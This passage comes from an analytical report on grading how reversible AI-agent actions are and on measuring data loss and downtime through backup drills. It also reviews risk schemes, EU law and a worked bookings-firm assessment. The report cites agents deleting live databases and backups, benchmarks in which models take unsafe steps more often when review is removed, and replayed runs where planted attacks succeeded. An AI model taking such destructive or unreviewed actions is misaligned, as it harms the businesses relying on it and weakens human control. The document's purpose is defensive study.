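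The result for comprehensiveness is also odd, because it implies that people would rather leave some of the harm unrepaired. The researchers suggest that thorough plans may have looked complicated or slow. Slowness is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the regression already controls for the speed rating. People may also have doubted that an agent could carry out a long list of steps, or they may have found it hard to rate closely related attributes separately.

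The weights also varied by scenario. Speed mattered more for routing city traffic, while communication and autonomy mattered more for mental health support. A single set of weights would miss these differences, just as a single hourly price for downtime misses the difference between an outage at noon and one at midnight.

Individual preferences varied too. For 130 of the pairs, two people rated the same plans, and their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as genuine disagreement about what makes a good recovery, but some of it could be carelessness or confusion, and the score can't be used to tell which. Either way, an average preference may be a poor guide to what a particular customer wants.

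They then trained a small language model on these choices to score new plans. For each of 50 test tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted ten recovery plans and carried out the one with the highest score. The tasks included recovering files, stopping malicious programs and dealing with exposed personal data. People watched videos of the repairs and compared them with repairs by the same agent without this help. From their choices, the researchers estimated that people would prefer the repair from the highest-scoring plan 67% of the time. The estimate was 61% when a general-purpose model chose the plan using a written description of the eight attributes.

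Those viewers were told to favour the faster agent if both achieved the same result, so the test partly rewarded speed. It also measured which repair people preferred, not how much data or service each repair recovered.

Preference ratings can help a firm choose how to respond after an incident, but it needs prices to decide what to spend on backups beforehand. After the agent wrongly cancels 300 bookings, staff might either email an apology within the hour and offer to reinstate each booking, or audit the whole database first and email everyone the next day. The ratings, which come from people who imagined being affected, favour the quick, narrow plan. But a rating of 4 out of 5 for speed doesn't correspond to any number of hours or dollars, so the owner can't use it to decide whether a second backup is worth $16,600 a year.

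## How agent risk assessments grade reversibility

For the bookings firm, the same deletion costs $13,250, $55,000 or more than $2 million, depending on which copies of the data survive. A risk assessment has to grade the deletion before it happens, usually to decide whether the agent may go ahead without asking anyone. Most published schemes use a short list of classes or a single score. A scheme that measures damage well should at least grade the $13,250 deletion differently from the $2 million one.

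### Sorting actions into classes

Waghmare and Sufi, who tested what happens to later work when somebody undoes an agent's edit, grade actions from R0 to R4. Each class comes with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell someone |
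| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

The software classifies a call by looking up the tool in a registry and applying rules to the call's details. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. A firm can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but this never lowers the class of a disclosure.

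None of the five criteria includes a number of hours or an amount of data. The registry has an optional field for an undo window, but the window doesn't affect the class. With the nightly backup, the 16:00 deletion permanently destroys 14 hours of bookings, which makes it R4. It is also R4 if the newest surviving copy is 30 days old. With point-in-time recovery, a strict reader would choose R4 because a few moments of data are gone. A more forgiving reader would choose R3 because staff have to run the restore. The most expensive version of the deletion costs 164 times as much as the cheapest, but the two are at most one class apart.

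This matters less if the only question is whether the agent should ask first. An agent should not delete a live database on its own, however good the backups are, and both R3 and R4 prevent that. The classes are much less useful for telling an owner whether better backups would reduce the risk.

Reversibility grades also depend heavily on who assigns them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning it interacts with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes. Read-only tools became R0 and open-world tools became R4. Of the remaining tools, those labelled destructive became R3 and the others became R1.

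The labels and the registry gave different classes for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The labels were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. No combination of labels produces R2, so all 13 comparable tools that the registry classed as R2 were mismatches. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. The labels would have added that requirement for 41 and removed it for 20.

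It isn't clear which side was right. An AI system helped to draft the registry, and its entries still count as drafts. The only human review came from Sufi, one of its authors. He rated 148 tools, but for 139 of them he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. At least one of the AI system's proposals was wrong, as it classed a browser tool as R0 although the tool could save its output to a file.

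Waghmare and Sufi say that this review measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same assumptions. They would be less likely to disagree about the age of a backup, which they could look up, or the length of a test restore, which they could time.

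The finer classes also didn't clearly improve the gate. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and counted how often different rules would have paused a harmful action. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, a simple rule that distinguished reading from writing caught 18. Their own gate caught all 29, with only nine more requests for approval than the simple rule across 1,209 harmless runs. But when they counted visits to web pages as ordinary reading instead of possible leaks, their gate also caught 18.

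Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar types for a different problem, in which a user changes her mind while an agent is partway through a job:

- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists, such as deleting a file that the agent has just created.
- **Compensable:** there is no exact inverse, but a further action leaves an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
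- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Their examples include deleting unique data that has no backup.

The name of the first type is slightly misleading. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so setting a price to $50 is idempotent even though it changes the price.

The Irreversibility Cost Principle, derived from these types, describes what happens when a user's new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done. If the action was idempotent, the conflict adds no burden. If it was reversible, the agent must carry out the inverse action, which usually takes little effort. If it was compensable, the burden of compensation is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

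Each part of the principle follows from the definitions, so the principle is not evidence about how agents behave. In practice, it means that a more intelligent agent can't reduce these costs after it has acted. A firm can reduce them only by changing the tools beforehand, for example by adding a way to cancel or undo an action.

They also propose a reversibility ratio, ρ, which is the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that a job with n steps should be expected to include at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable consequences. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that are neither idempotent nor reversible at least as often as their share of the list. Suppose an agent has four tools and one of them sends emails. The ratio is 0.75, so a 12-step job should be expected to include at least three emails, but the agent may well read for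 11 steps and then send one email. The ratio is also the same whether an email goes to one customer or 10,000.

Their formula defines the cost of a change of plan as the cost of compensation plus the cost of abandoned work. They express both in abstract units and leave clock time out of their model of the agent's state, because nobody can recover it. This makes sense for choosing how far back to roll an agent. In 1,008 simulated jobs, their method produced work of about the same quality as a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. When a business is damaged, though, time offline is part of the harm, and it accounts for $13,000 of the bookings firm's $55,000. The formula works with any costs that can be added together, so a planner could include downtime in dollars.

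Both schemes depend on a limit to acceptable data loss, but neither gives it a value. Restoring the copy from 02:00 loses 14 hours of data, so it is not an exact inverse of the deletion. It counts as compensation if the owner finds that loss acceptable, and otherwise the deletion is irreversible. With the same backup, the deletion is compensable under an RPO of 24 hours but irreversible under an RPO of one hour.

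### Whether agents notice the difference

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are more careful when an action is hard to undo. It also tested how they respond to five other features of a situation: the severity of the direct harm, the number of people or things affected, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect.

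The researchers began with 157 recorded tasks in which an agent could cause harm by accident. They cut each recording off at a risky decision and, where the task allowed it, changed only one feature. To make an action less reversible, for example, they might replace a soft delete, which keeps the file recoverable, with a permanent one. Twenty models then wrote the next step, and a panel of three of those models judged whether each step was safe.

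Shang and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which the affected thing can return to its earlier state. They include practical limits, so a confidential post that is later deleted is still irreversible if people have read it, and they also consider whether backups exist. Their test compares more reversible situations with less reversible ones but doesn't assign each a degree of reversibility. It can show whether a model hesitates before a permanent deletion, but not whether it treats an hour-old backup differently from a month-old one.

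The results are a reason not to rely on the agent's own judgment. Leading models took an unsafe step in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do exactly what the user had asked, but in 27% to 40% of cases when there wasn't. With no safe way available, most general-purpose models with publicly available weights took an unsafe step in 58% to 83% of cases. Removing the chance for someone to review the action turned 45 of 86 previously safe responses into unsafe ones. A panel of five models matched human safety judgments in about 79% of the cases that people also labelled, and the panel of three was about as accurate across all the labels. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but all 20 models took unsafe steps more often when no safe way existed.

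### Scoring the cost of getting back

A numerical score can show differences that a class hides. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent permissions, suggest giving every requested action a risk score R, which is the largest of three numbers:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality reflects how sensitive the data is, and scope reflects how far the effects could spread. Irreversibility reflects how much money, computing or time it would take to restore the system to its state before the action, so recovery time can enter the score directly. Reading data scores low for irreversibility, while sending an email or deleting logs gets the maximum.

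The assessment then divides the system's trust score for the agent's information and tools by the risk. The agent may act if the result is high, a person decides if it is in the middle, and the system blocks the action if it is low.

Suppose the bookings firm's agent has a trust score of 0.8 and tries to change the structure of the live database. Confidentiality is 0.2 and scope is 0.6. With only a nightly backup, irreversibility is 0.9, so the result is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, and the system blocks the change. Point-in-time recovery reduces irreversibility to 0.3. Scope is now the largest of the three numbers, so the result rises to 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, above the threshold of 1.2 that Shi and colleagues use in one of their examples. Improving recovery further would not change the result, because scope would still be the largest number.

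More seriously, the cost of a restore is a poor measure of how much data stays missing afterwards. Loading a 30-day-old copy may take as long as loading last night's, and both could put the firm back online after 6.5 hours. The two cases would get the same score on restoration time, although the older copy loses about 51 times as much data. Shi and colleagues also leave it to the user to choose a cost measure for each type of action. In their example of a phone assistant that buys tickets, they simply assign a risk of 0.9 because the apps handle payments.

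An older measure, which Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent, has an explicit formula for time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first published in 2018. They wanted to discourage an AI system from causing side effects while it pursued a goal, and one of their building blocks was discounted reachability. If the system needs N steps to return to an earlier state by the quickest route, the state scores:

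reachability = γᴺ

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the score falls. A state that the system can never reach again scores 0. If each step is an hour and γ is 0.99, the scores look like this:

| Time until the earlier state returns | Score |
|---|---|
| 6.5 hours, as at the bookings firm | 0.94 |
| 30 hours | 0.74 |
| 14 days, as in Atlassian's longest outages | 0.03 |
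| Never | 0 |

The value of γ reflects how much a delay matters. At 0.99 per hour, the score halves about every 69 hours. A firm that can tolerate only a day offline might prefer 0.97, which halves the score about every 23 hours. At that rate, a 6.5-hour outage scores 0.82 and a 30-hour outage scores 0.40.

This works well for recovery time but badly for lost data. The score of 0.94 applies only if the earlier state is fully restored, but the bookings firm's database comes back without 14 hours of bookings. If nobody can recreate them, the earlier state can't be fully restored and the score is 0. The 30-day-old copy also scores 0, and so does point-in-time recovery if it loses a single booking.

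Krakovna and colleagues recognised the same weakness in a different setting, where a robot gets the maximum penalty whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. They proposed relative reachability, which averages, over every possible state of the world, how much less reachable the agent has made that state compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Breaking more vases rules out more states, so the penalty increases.

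With every state weighted equally, it increases too fast to be useful for a database. Suppose each booking is a record that staff can delete but can't recreate once it is lost. Losing one booking rules out every state that contains it, which is half of them. If delays don't count, losing k bookings gives a penalty of:

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The penalty is 0.5 for one lost booking, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. At ten bookings an hour, restoring the nightly backup would lose about 140 bookings and restoring the 30-day-old copy about 7,200, but the two penalties are practically identical.

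To reflect partial data loss, the measure needs a way to say how similar the restored state is to the earlier one. One simple option is to multiply the two:

score = similarity × γᴺ

Suppose the firm has 2,000 upcoming bookings and measures similarity as the share of them that the restored copy contains. The nightly backup is missing 140 bookings, so its similarity is 0.93. The 30-day-old copy is missing 1,800, so its similarity is 0.10. If both take 6.5 hours to restore and γ is 0.99, the restores score 0.87 and 0.09, which is a much more sensible difference.

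The similarity measure depends on a judgment about which records matter. This one ignores past bookings, which a tax inspector would care about. Multiplying also hides where the harm came from, because a restore that recovered every booking but took 14 hours would score 0.87 too.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Scale | Main inputs | Does lost data count? | Does recovery time count? |
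|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | Five classes | The tool, the details of the call, saved copies, who can restore them | Only whether the loss is acceptable | Only whether the effort has a limit |
| Zhai and colleagues | Four types, plus a ratio | Whether an inverse or compensation exists | Only whether the result is acceptable | Not by default |
| Shang and colleagues | More or less reversible | A rewritten scenario | Whether a backup exists | No set measure |
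| Shi and colleagues | A number | Cost of restoring the earlier state | No | Yes, if the user chooses time as the cost |
| Krakovna and colleagues (discounted reachability) | 0 to 1 | Steps needed to return | All or nothing | Yes |

### What researchers report about recovery

An assessor who wanted to add recovery time and data loss to any of these schemes would find few published figures. *Always-On Agents* coded 435 works and found that 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The survey also found no quantified recovery point or recovery time objectives.

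The survey describes its counts as scoping estimates, so the true share of work on rollback may be different. Eight rounds of its search targeted subjects such as rollback, deletion and permissions and added 171 works, which should have made rollback look more common than it is. Interest seems to be growing, since the share of works with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. The survey lists MTTR-A among the first attempts to measure recovery, though MTTR-A measures how long the agents' reasoning takes to recover, not how long it takes to restore the data they damaged.

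Later in 2026, somebody did collect outcomes. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public reports of recovery features in real use. The study covered 38 products and open-source systems that run agents, along with 12 research systems. It found 128 reports, all from the first group:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 |
| Partial recovery | 54 |
| Failure | 45 |
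| Unclear | 10 |

Rollback led to a full recovery in only one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes too. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because people could use them to work out what had gone wrong.

Hapuarachchi warns against reading these figures as failure rates. For 98 of the 128, the only evidence from users came from problem reports on GitHub, which people rarely file when an undo works. AI agents also assigned the initial labels, though Hapuarachchi checked every final one. The figures are still useful for seeing what people record after an accident. "Partial recovery" is the largest group, and it could include both a user who lost one setting and one who lost a month of work. Recording the age of the restored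 copy and how long it took to restore would distinguish those cases.

### Where the two objectives already appear

Some work on agents uses RPO and RTO, though not always for the damage an agent causes. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, applies them to the system that controls the agents. In this design, an agent can't send a payment or change a record itself. It submits a proposal to a central service, which carries it out only after checking that the rules and facts behind it are still current.

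If the service fails, its recovery time determines how long the agents have to wait. Salas also requires a recovery point of zero for the service's releases and its receipts for completed actions. The bookings firm would need such receipts to compensate for its 300 wrongly cancelled bookings. But the two objectives would not measure how much booking data an agent had destroyed. In a small test of the design, the service detected all eight actions that bypassed it, but Salas does not claim that the service could reverse them.

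Backup companies, which have products to sell, apply the terms to agent damage more directly. Druva points out that an RPO offers little protection if one credential can reach both the live data and the backups. It also notes that recovery can take far longer than the RTO when an agent's changes look like ordinary work, because staff may spend days finding a clean copy.

Druva is less careful with the details. It claims that a shared credential reduces the firm's real RPO to zero, but an RPO of zero is the strictest possible target and means that the firm must lose no data. Druva presumably means that the firm may have no recovery point left. It also describes what is evidently the PocketOS deletion without mentioning that the host later recovered the newer data. It recommends isolated backups that nobody can delete and software that automatically finds a clean copy, both of which it sells.

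### Two approaches in EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 12 requires a firm to set a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each function, considering whether the function is critical or important and how its failure could affect the market. The time objectives must also allow the firm to meet its agreed service levels in extreme scenarios.

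Article 12 also covers some things that the two objectives don't measure. If a firm restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source of the data. After an incident, the firm must check and reconcile its records, including any it rebuilds from outside sources. Article 12 doesn't single out AI agents, but a bank would need the same objectives whether an agent or a fire destroyed its database.

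The EU AI Act treats reversibility as a yes-or-no question. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The other grounds are death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

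The Act doesn't define "irreversible". On a literal reading, if an AI system shut down a region's water supply for two weeks and engineers then restored it completely, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The incident might still qualify if people became ill, but the two-week outage alone wouldn't be enough. Under DORA, a bank that was offline for two weeks would almost certainly have missed its RTO, even if it recovered every record.

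The reporting deadline makes "irreversible" harder to apply. Article 73 gives the provider at most two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure after becoming aware of it. PocketOS doesn't run critical infrastructure, but its case shows how uncertain reversibility can be at that stage. Its loss looked permanent until the host recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Before then, nobody at PocketOS could have said whether the damage was irreversible, but they could have reported the age of their newest usable copy and how long their customers had been without their records.

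## Using the two measures in an agent risk assessment

An organisation can estimate data loss and downtime before an agent damages anything. On the morning of the PocketOS deletion, the newest copy that staff could restore without the host's help was already three months old. Staff would have discovered this if they had checked which backups the agent's token could delete.

There doesn't seem to be a published procedure for assessing agents in this way, but existing guidance covers parts of one. NIST's contingency planning process has seven steps: write a policy, analyse the business impact of an outage, identify preventive controls, develop recovery strategies, write the plan, test it and maintain it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which gives advice from six security agencies in five countries, recommends giving agents minimum permissions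 and requiring a human to approve their decisions at certain points. The remaining steps are inferences from the evidence on backups and failed restores.

| Step | Published guidance or inference? |
|---|---|
| 1. List what the agent's credentials reach | Minimum permissions are published advice; listing the backups too is an inference |
| 2. Define damage scenarios | Testing against realistic threats is published advice; the choice of four scenarios is an inference |
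| 3. Find the newest clean copy out of reach in each scenario | Inference |
| 4. Measure data loss and downtime in a restore drill | Testing the plan is published advice; withholding the copies an agent could delete is an inference |
| 5. Record ranges and the chance that the restore fails | Inference |
| 6. Compare the results with what the organisation can tolerate | Published advice (business impact analysis) |
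| 7. List residue separately | Inference |
| 8. Set the agent's permissions | Human approval is published advice; basing it on the drill results is an inference |

### Finding the copy that would survive

The list in step 1 should cover every password and token the agent holds or could find, including any left in unrelated files, as happened at PocketOS. For each credential, staff write down what it can send, change or delete, including backups. Trying the credential in a test account is safer than trusting its label. PocketOS's founder, for example, believed that his token only managed web domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check permissions only when the agent starts, because an old approval can keep working after circumstances have changed.

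Step 2 needs at least four scenarios:

- **Deletion:** the agent deletes the live data, but the backups survive.
- **Silent corruption:** the agent changes records wrongly and the service keeps running.
- **Deletion including backups:** the agent deletes the live data and every copy it can reach.
- **Outside action:** the agent sends messages, pays money or discloses data.

Step 3 is to find, for each scenario, the newest clean copy that the agent can't reach. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments that support judging copies by whether the agent can reach them. The researchers attacked the stored state of agents, then restored it from two kinds of backup storage, one of which was protected. Both worked after ordinary corruption. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only the protected storage survived, and it allowed a full restore after all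 eight attacks tested.

Storing backups away from the live data is a poor substitute for this test, because a second site doesn't help if the agent's token gives access to both. NIST includes a second storage site in its standard controls for federal systems of moderate or high impact, but not for those of low impact.

The newest copy may also be the wrong one to restore. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved document, then saves an edit that fails a required check, and then crashes. Restoring the latest version would bring back the failed edit. In their tests, software could restore a rejected version exactly, repair it and finish the task, so neither the restore nor the finished document showed that the software had started from a rejected version. Staff should therefore record when each copy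 was made and when it last passed a check.

### Running the drill

In step 4, staff restore the data using only what the scenario leaves them. If the agent could have deleted every backup in the main cloud account, staff work without those backups. They restore to a separate server so that a mistake in the drill can't overwrite live data. At least one drill should start without warning in the evening, when the person who authorises restores may be hard to reach.

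A simple way to measure the data-loss window is to have a program add a dummy booking every minute, with the time in its name. If the drill simulates a deletion at 16:00 and the newest dummy booking in the restored copy is from 15:55, the window is five minutes. The downtime should include the time spent finding the copy and getting permission to restore it.

Silent corruption needs a different drill, in which somebody plants known errors in a test copy of the database and staff measure how long their normal checks take to find them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends similar trials for agents in general, run in an isolated environment and including "chaos testing", in which engineers cause failures on purpose. *Always-On Agents* proposes scoring agents on both the quality of their answers and how well their stored state recovers.

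The drill should also count the good work that a restore removes. In *Self-State Attacks*, the researchers added one legitimate update before each restore in their main comparison, and every successful restore removed it. They also found that sessions in normal use changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 stored items, depending on the type of work. The same rollback could therefore erase almost nothing for one team and several changes a day for another.

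### How much a few drills can prove

Step 5 records a range because a single drill gives only one number. The bookings firm's nightly copy can be up to 24 hours old. At the prices used earlier ($2,000 for each hour of downtime and $3,000 for each hour of lost data), a deletion with a 6.5-hour outage would therefore cost between $13,000 and $85,000, depending on the time of day.

The chance that a restore fails is harder to measure. Suppose that n drills in a row succeed. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

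highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 successful monthly drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on the restore failure rate is still 22%. It takes 59 successes to bring it down to 5%. Few firms will run that many drills, and the drills may not be independent, because the same hidden fault could affect all of them. An assessor who writes "restore failure: 0%" after a year of successful drills is therefore claiming much more than the drills have shown.

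Step 6 compares each scenario's data-loss window with the firm's RPO, its downtime with the RTO, and its downtime plus catch-up time with the maximum tolerable downtime. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, adds a check on the recovery itself. It runs recovery procedures through scenarios to find the first safety limit that breaks between detection and the end of recovery. Recovery is infeasible if that limit is the one the procedure was meant to protect, and unsafe if the recovery breaks a different one. A full rollback after the time-zone accident resembles the unsafe case, since it would fix 400 bookings but erase 660 good ones.

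In step 7, staff list residue on its own lines, with the number of people affected, the compensation available and any deadline for offering it. If an assessor leaves residue out, a scenario with no data loss or downtime looks harmless. Shang and colleagues also distinguish restoring data from reversing its consequences.

### The bookings firm's assessment

The bookings firm has point-in-time recovery, and its agent normally holds only a database password. The firm estimates a 0.1 chance that the agent could also delete the backups. In that case, the newest copy the agent couldn't reach is 30 days old.

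Two of the scenarios need further assumptions. Correcting a wrong booking in the live data costs $50 in staff time and apologies. If the agent wrongly cancels 300 bookings, staff can reinstate the records without a full rollback, but 100 customers don't come back, at a cost of $300 each.

| Scenario | Newest clean copy out of reach | Data-loss window | Downtime | Residue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
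| Deletion | 5 minutes old | 5 minutes | 6.5 hours | None | $13,250 |
| Silent corruption, corrected in the live data | From just before the change | None | None | 400 wrong bookings | $20,000 |
| Deletion including backups | 30 days old | 30 days | 6.5 hours | None | $2,173,000 |
| Deletion including backups, after moving one nightly copy out of reach | 14 hours old | 14 hours | 6.5 hours | None | $55,000 |
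| Outside action | Doesn't help | None | None | 300 emails and refunds | $30,000 |

With an RPO of 24 hours and an RTO of 8 hours, only the 30-day-old copy misses a target. The firm can fix this by sending one copy a night to a different company, under a password that the agent never has. The loss in the worst scenario falls from $2,173,000 to $55,000. The expected loss per deletion was $229,225, and it becomes:

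0.9 × $13,250 + 0.1 × $55,000 = $17,425

The firm gets this 92% reduction without changing the agent or needing a better estimate of how often agents make mistakes.

The saving depends on the agent being unable to reach the copy. The program that sends the copy runs in the main cloud account and needs a password for the second company. If that password also allows deletion, an agent with control of the cloud account could use it to delete the copies. The second company should accept new copies under that password but refuse to delete or overwrite old ones. It should also keep copies from several nights, in case the agent corrupts the data before the program sends it.

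The $17,425 figure also depends on the copy always restoring. If the firm has to use the 30-day-old copy when this one fails, each percentage point in the chance of failure adds about $2,100 to the expected loss. A year of successful drills can't rule out a 22% chance of failure, which would raise the expected loss to about $64,000, still far below $229,225.

A drill may also show that the second company's copy is slower to restore. At a quarter of the usual speed, copying 2 TB takes 11.1 hours instead of 2.8, and the downtime rises to 14.8 hours. The firm would lose about $71,700 and miss its RTO. It could pay for a faster connection or accept a longer RTO for this scenario only. Accepting a longer RTO seems reasonable when the alternative is losing a month of bookings.

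None of this reduces the $30,000 from outside action. For that, the firm has to restrict what the agent may do.

### Limits on what an agent may do unapproved

Step 8 can use the same prices. Suppose the firm's owner will accept a loss of up to $5,000 from actions that nobody approved. The agent always needs approval to change the structure of the live database, because a 6.5-hour outage costs $13,000 even if no data is lost. Without approval, it may edit up to 100 bookings, at $50 each, or cancel up to 50, since the 300 wrong cancellations cost an average of $100 each. If it does both, the combined loss must stay within $5,000.

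These limits have to apply to the period between checks, not to each job. If the agent may edit 100 bookings per job and runs ten jobs a day, it could get 1,000 bookings wrong before the daily check. The limits must also be in software that the agent can't change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends mechanisms to stop agents cleared for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier work by themselves.

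A permission that relies on a backup should end when the backup does. Waghmare and Sufi have a similar rule for single actions. When a firm lowers an action's class by saving the earlier state, the software must confirm the saved copy before the action runs. If saving fails, the original class applies again. A saved copy of one file also doesn't lower the class of a payment or a change to another file.

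The bookings firm could extend this rule to its whole database. The agent may edit bookings without approval only while the newest clean copy out of its reach is less than 24 hours old and the last successful drill is less than three months old. If a nightly copy fails, the agent has to ask for approval again from the next morning. This condition is stricter than simply having backups, and a program can check it.

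Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A dollar limit should therefore come with some outright prohibitions. For example, the firm's agent has no reason to email the full customer list, so it shouldn't be able to.

### Fields for incident reports

Better incident reports would help other organisations estimate these figures. The OECD's entry on PocketOS labels the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but has no field for the amount of data lost or the time to recover. The 30-hour outage appears only in an AI-generated summary.

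The AI Incident Database's entries on the Replit and Claude Opus 5 cases mention recovery, but the Replit entry doesn't give the length of the delay and the Claude Opus 5 entry doesn't give the age of the backup.

A few extra fields would be enough:

- **Times:** when the agent acted, when staff noticed and when service returned
- **Recovery point:** the time of the last record in the restored copy
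- **Copies:** which backups the agent's credentials could reach, and which survived
- **Later writes:** how much legitimate work the restore removed
- **Residue:** outside effects, and what the organisation did about them
- **Status:** the date of each figure, and whether it is provisional or final

Raw times are more useful than a single "time to recover" because readers can calculate the downtime from the starting point they prefer. The status field matters because early figures can be badly wrong, as they were at PocketOS.

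Companies may be reluctant to publish which backups an agent could reach, because an attacker could use the information. They could give it to a regulator or a database operator in confidence, or publish it after fixing the problem.

### Targets that pass for results

One objection to this approach is that people will fill in the form with untested targets, which will then look like measurements. A manager who writes "RPO: 24 hours" may believe that the firm can't lose more than a day of data, even if nobody has restored a backup for years.

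Separate columns for targets and drill results would help, as long as every result has a date and "not measured" is an acceptable answer. They can't solve the problem completely, because staff who know that managers will judge them on drills may choose a convenient time and a small database, making the result accurate but unrepresentative. An assessor should ask who chose the drill conditions.

### Recovery as an argument for more autonomy

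Good recovery figures may also encourage an organisation to give its agents more freedom. In *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*, Cassidy argues that fast recovery and a clear record of the agent's reasoning give organisations the confidence to use AI at scale. He works for Rubrik, which sells backup software and has a commercial interest in this argument. He also recommends giving agents only the access they need.

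The bookings firm's expected loss per deletion fell by a factor of about 13, so giving the agent about 13 times as many opportunities to delete the database would return the expected yearly loss to its earlier level. The residue would be worse than before, because an agent with 13 times as many chances to send wrong refunds would send about 13 times as many, and the new backup recovers none of them.

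Waghmare and Sufi found limited evidence of a similar problem when they replayed recorded agent runs. They simulated a policy that waives approval when the software has saved a copy of a private file. The policy removed 15 approval requests, 14 of them in runs where somebody had planted an attack and one in a harmless run. The numbers are small, and the saved copies restored every file in the simulation, but the waiver saved hardly any effort in normal use and mostly removed checks from the runs that most needed them.

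The joint guidance from the six agencies, as quoted by TinyFish, instead advises "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. Giving an agent some extra freedom can be sensible, for instance if it can affect only a test database that staff rebuild every night. The danger comes from applying a good recovery figure for one system to an agent that can also reach others. A separate limit on residue, which stays the same however good the backups are, would prevent the worst form of this mistake.

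### What an average hides

The third objection is the most serious: the $17,425 is an average, and an average can hide a loss that would close the firm.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this problem with tools from banking. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but write in a personal capacity. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. The version for agents is:

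expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is the breadth of the harm: how many records, accounts or systems the action can reach. The probability depends on how many steps the agent takes before somebody reviews its work. If each of T steps has a chance h of being harmful:

probability = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If h, the chance of a harmful action at each step, is 0.4%, a 12-step job has a 4.7% chance of at least one harmful action, and a 24-step job has a 9.2% chance. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives slightly less than double the probability for twice the steps, although they say the probability more than doubles.

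Severity is where recovery comes in:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − chance of detecting it in time × chance of repairing it once detected)

If staff detect 90% of deletions in time and can repair 80% of those, 28% of the harm remains on average. For an irreversible action, the chance of repair is zero, so all of the harm remains.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors can understate the expected loss, because the factors often rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from staff and widens the agent's access. In a simulation of 500,000 sessions, Nagaraj and Lee found an average loss of $1,775, while the product of the separate averages was $838. Attacks took place in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs to illustrate the effect, so the figures don't describe any real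 agent.

They therefore also look at expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Their main result for a single agent is a lower limit on that figure. Let p be the chance of an irreversible event, θ (theta) the least that such an event costs, and w the share of cases that count as the worst:

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / w)

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 jobs, the bookings firm's agent sends customers' home addresses to a stranger, and that each leak costs at least $500,000. These jobs make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so the average loss across the worst 1% is at least $50,000. Better review and undo can reduce the recoverable losses almost to zero, but they can't reduce this $50,000, so they can't meet the owner's limit if it is $20,000. The firm has to prevent the leaks, for example by removing the agent's access to home addresses or to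 outgoing email.

The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Total harm is a sum of separate losses, and each control reduces a loss by a fixed proportion.
2. For recoverable losses, more review or better undo always helps, and enough of it brings the loss close to zero.
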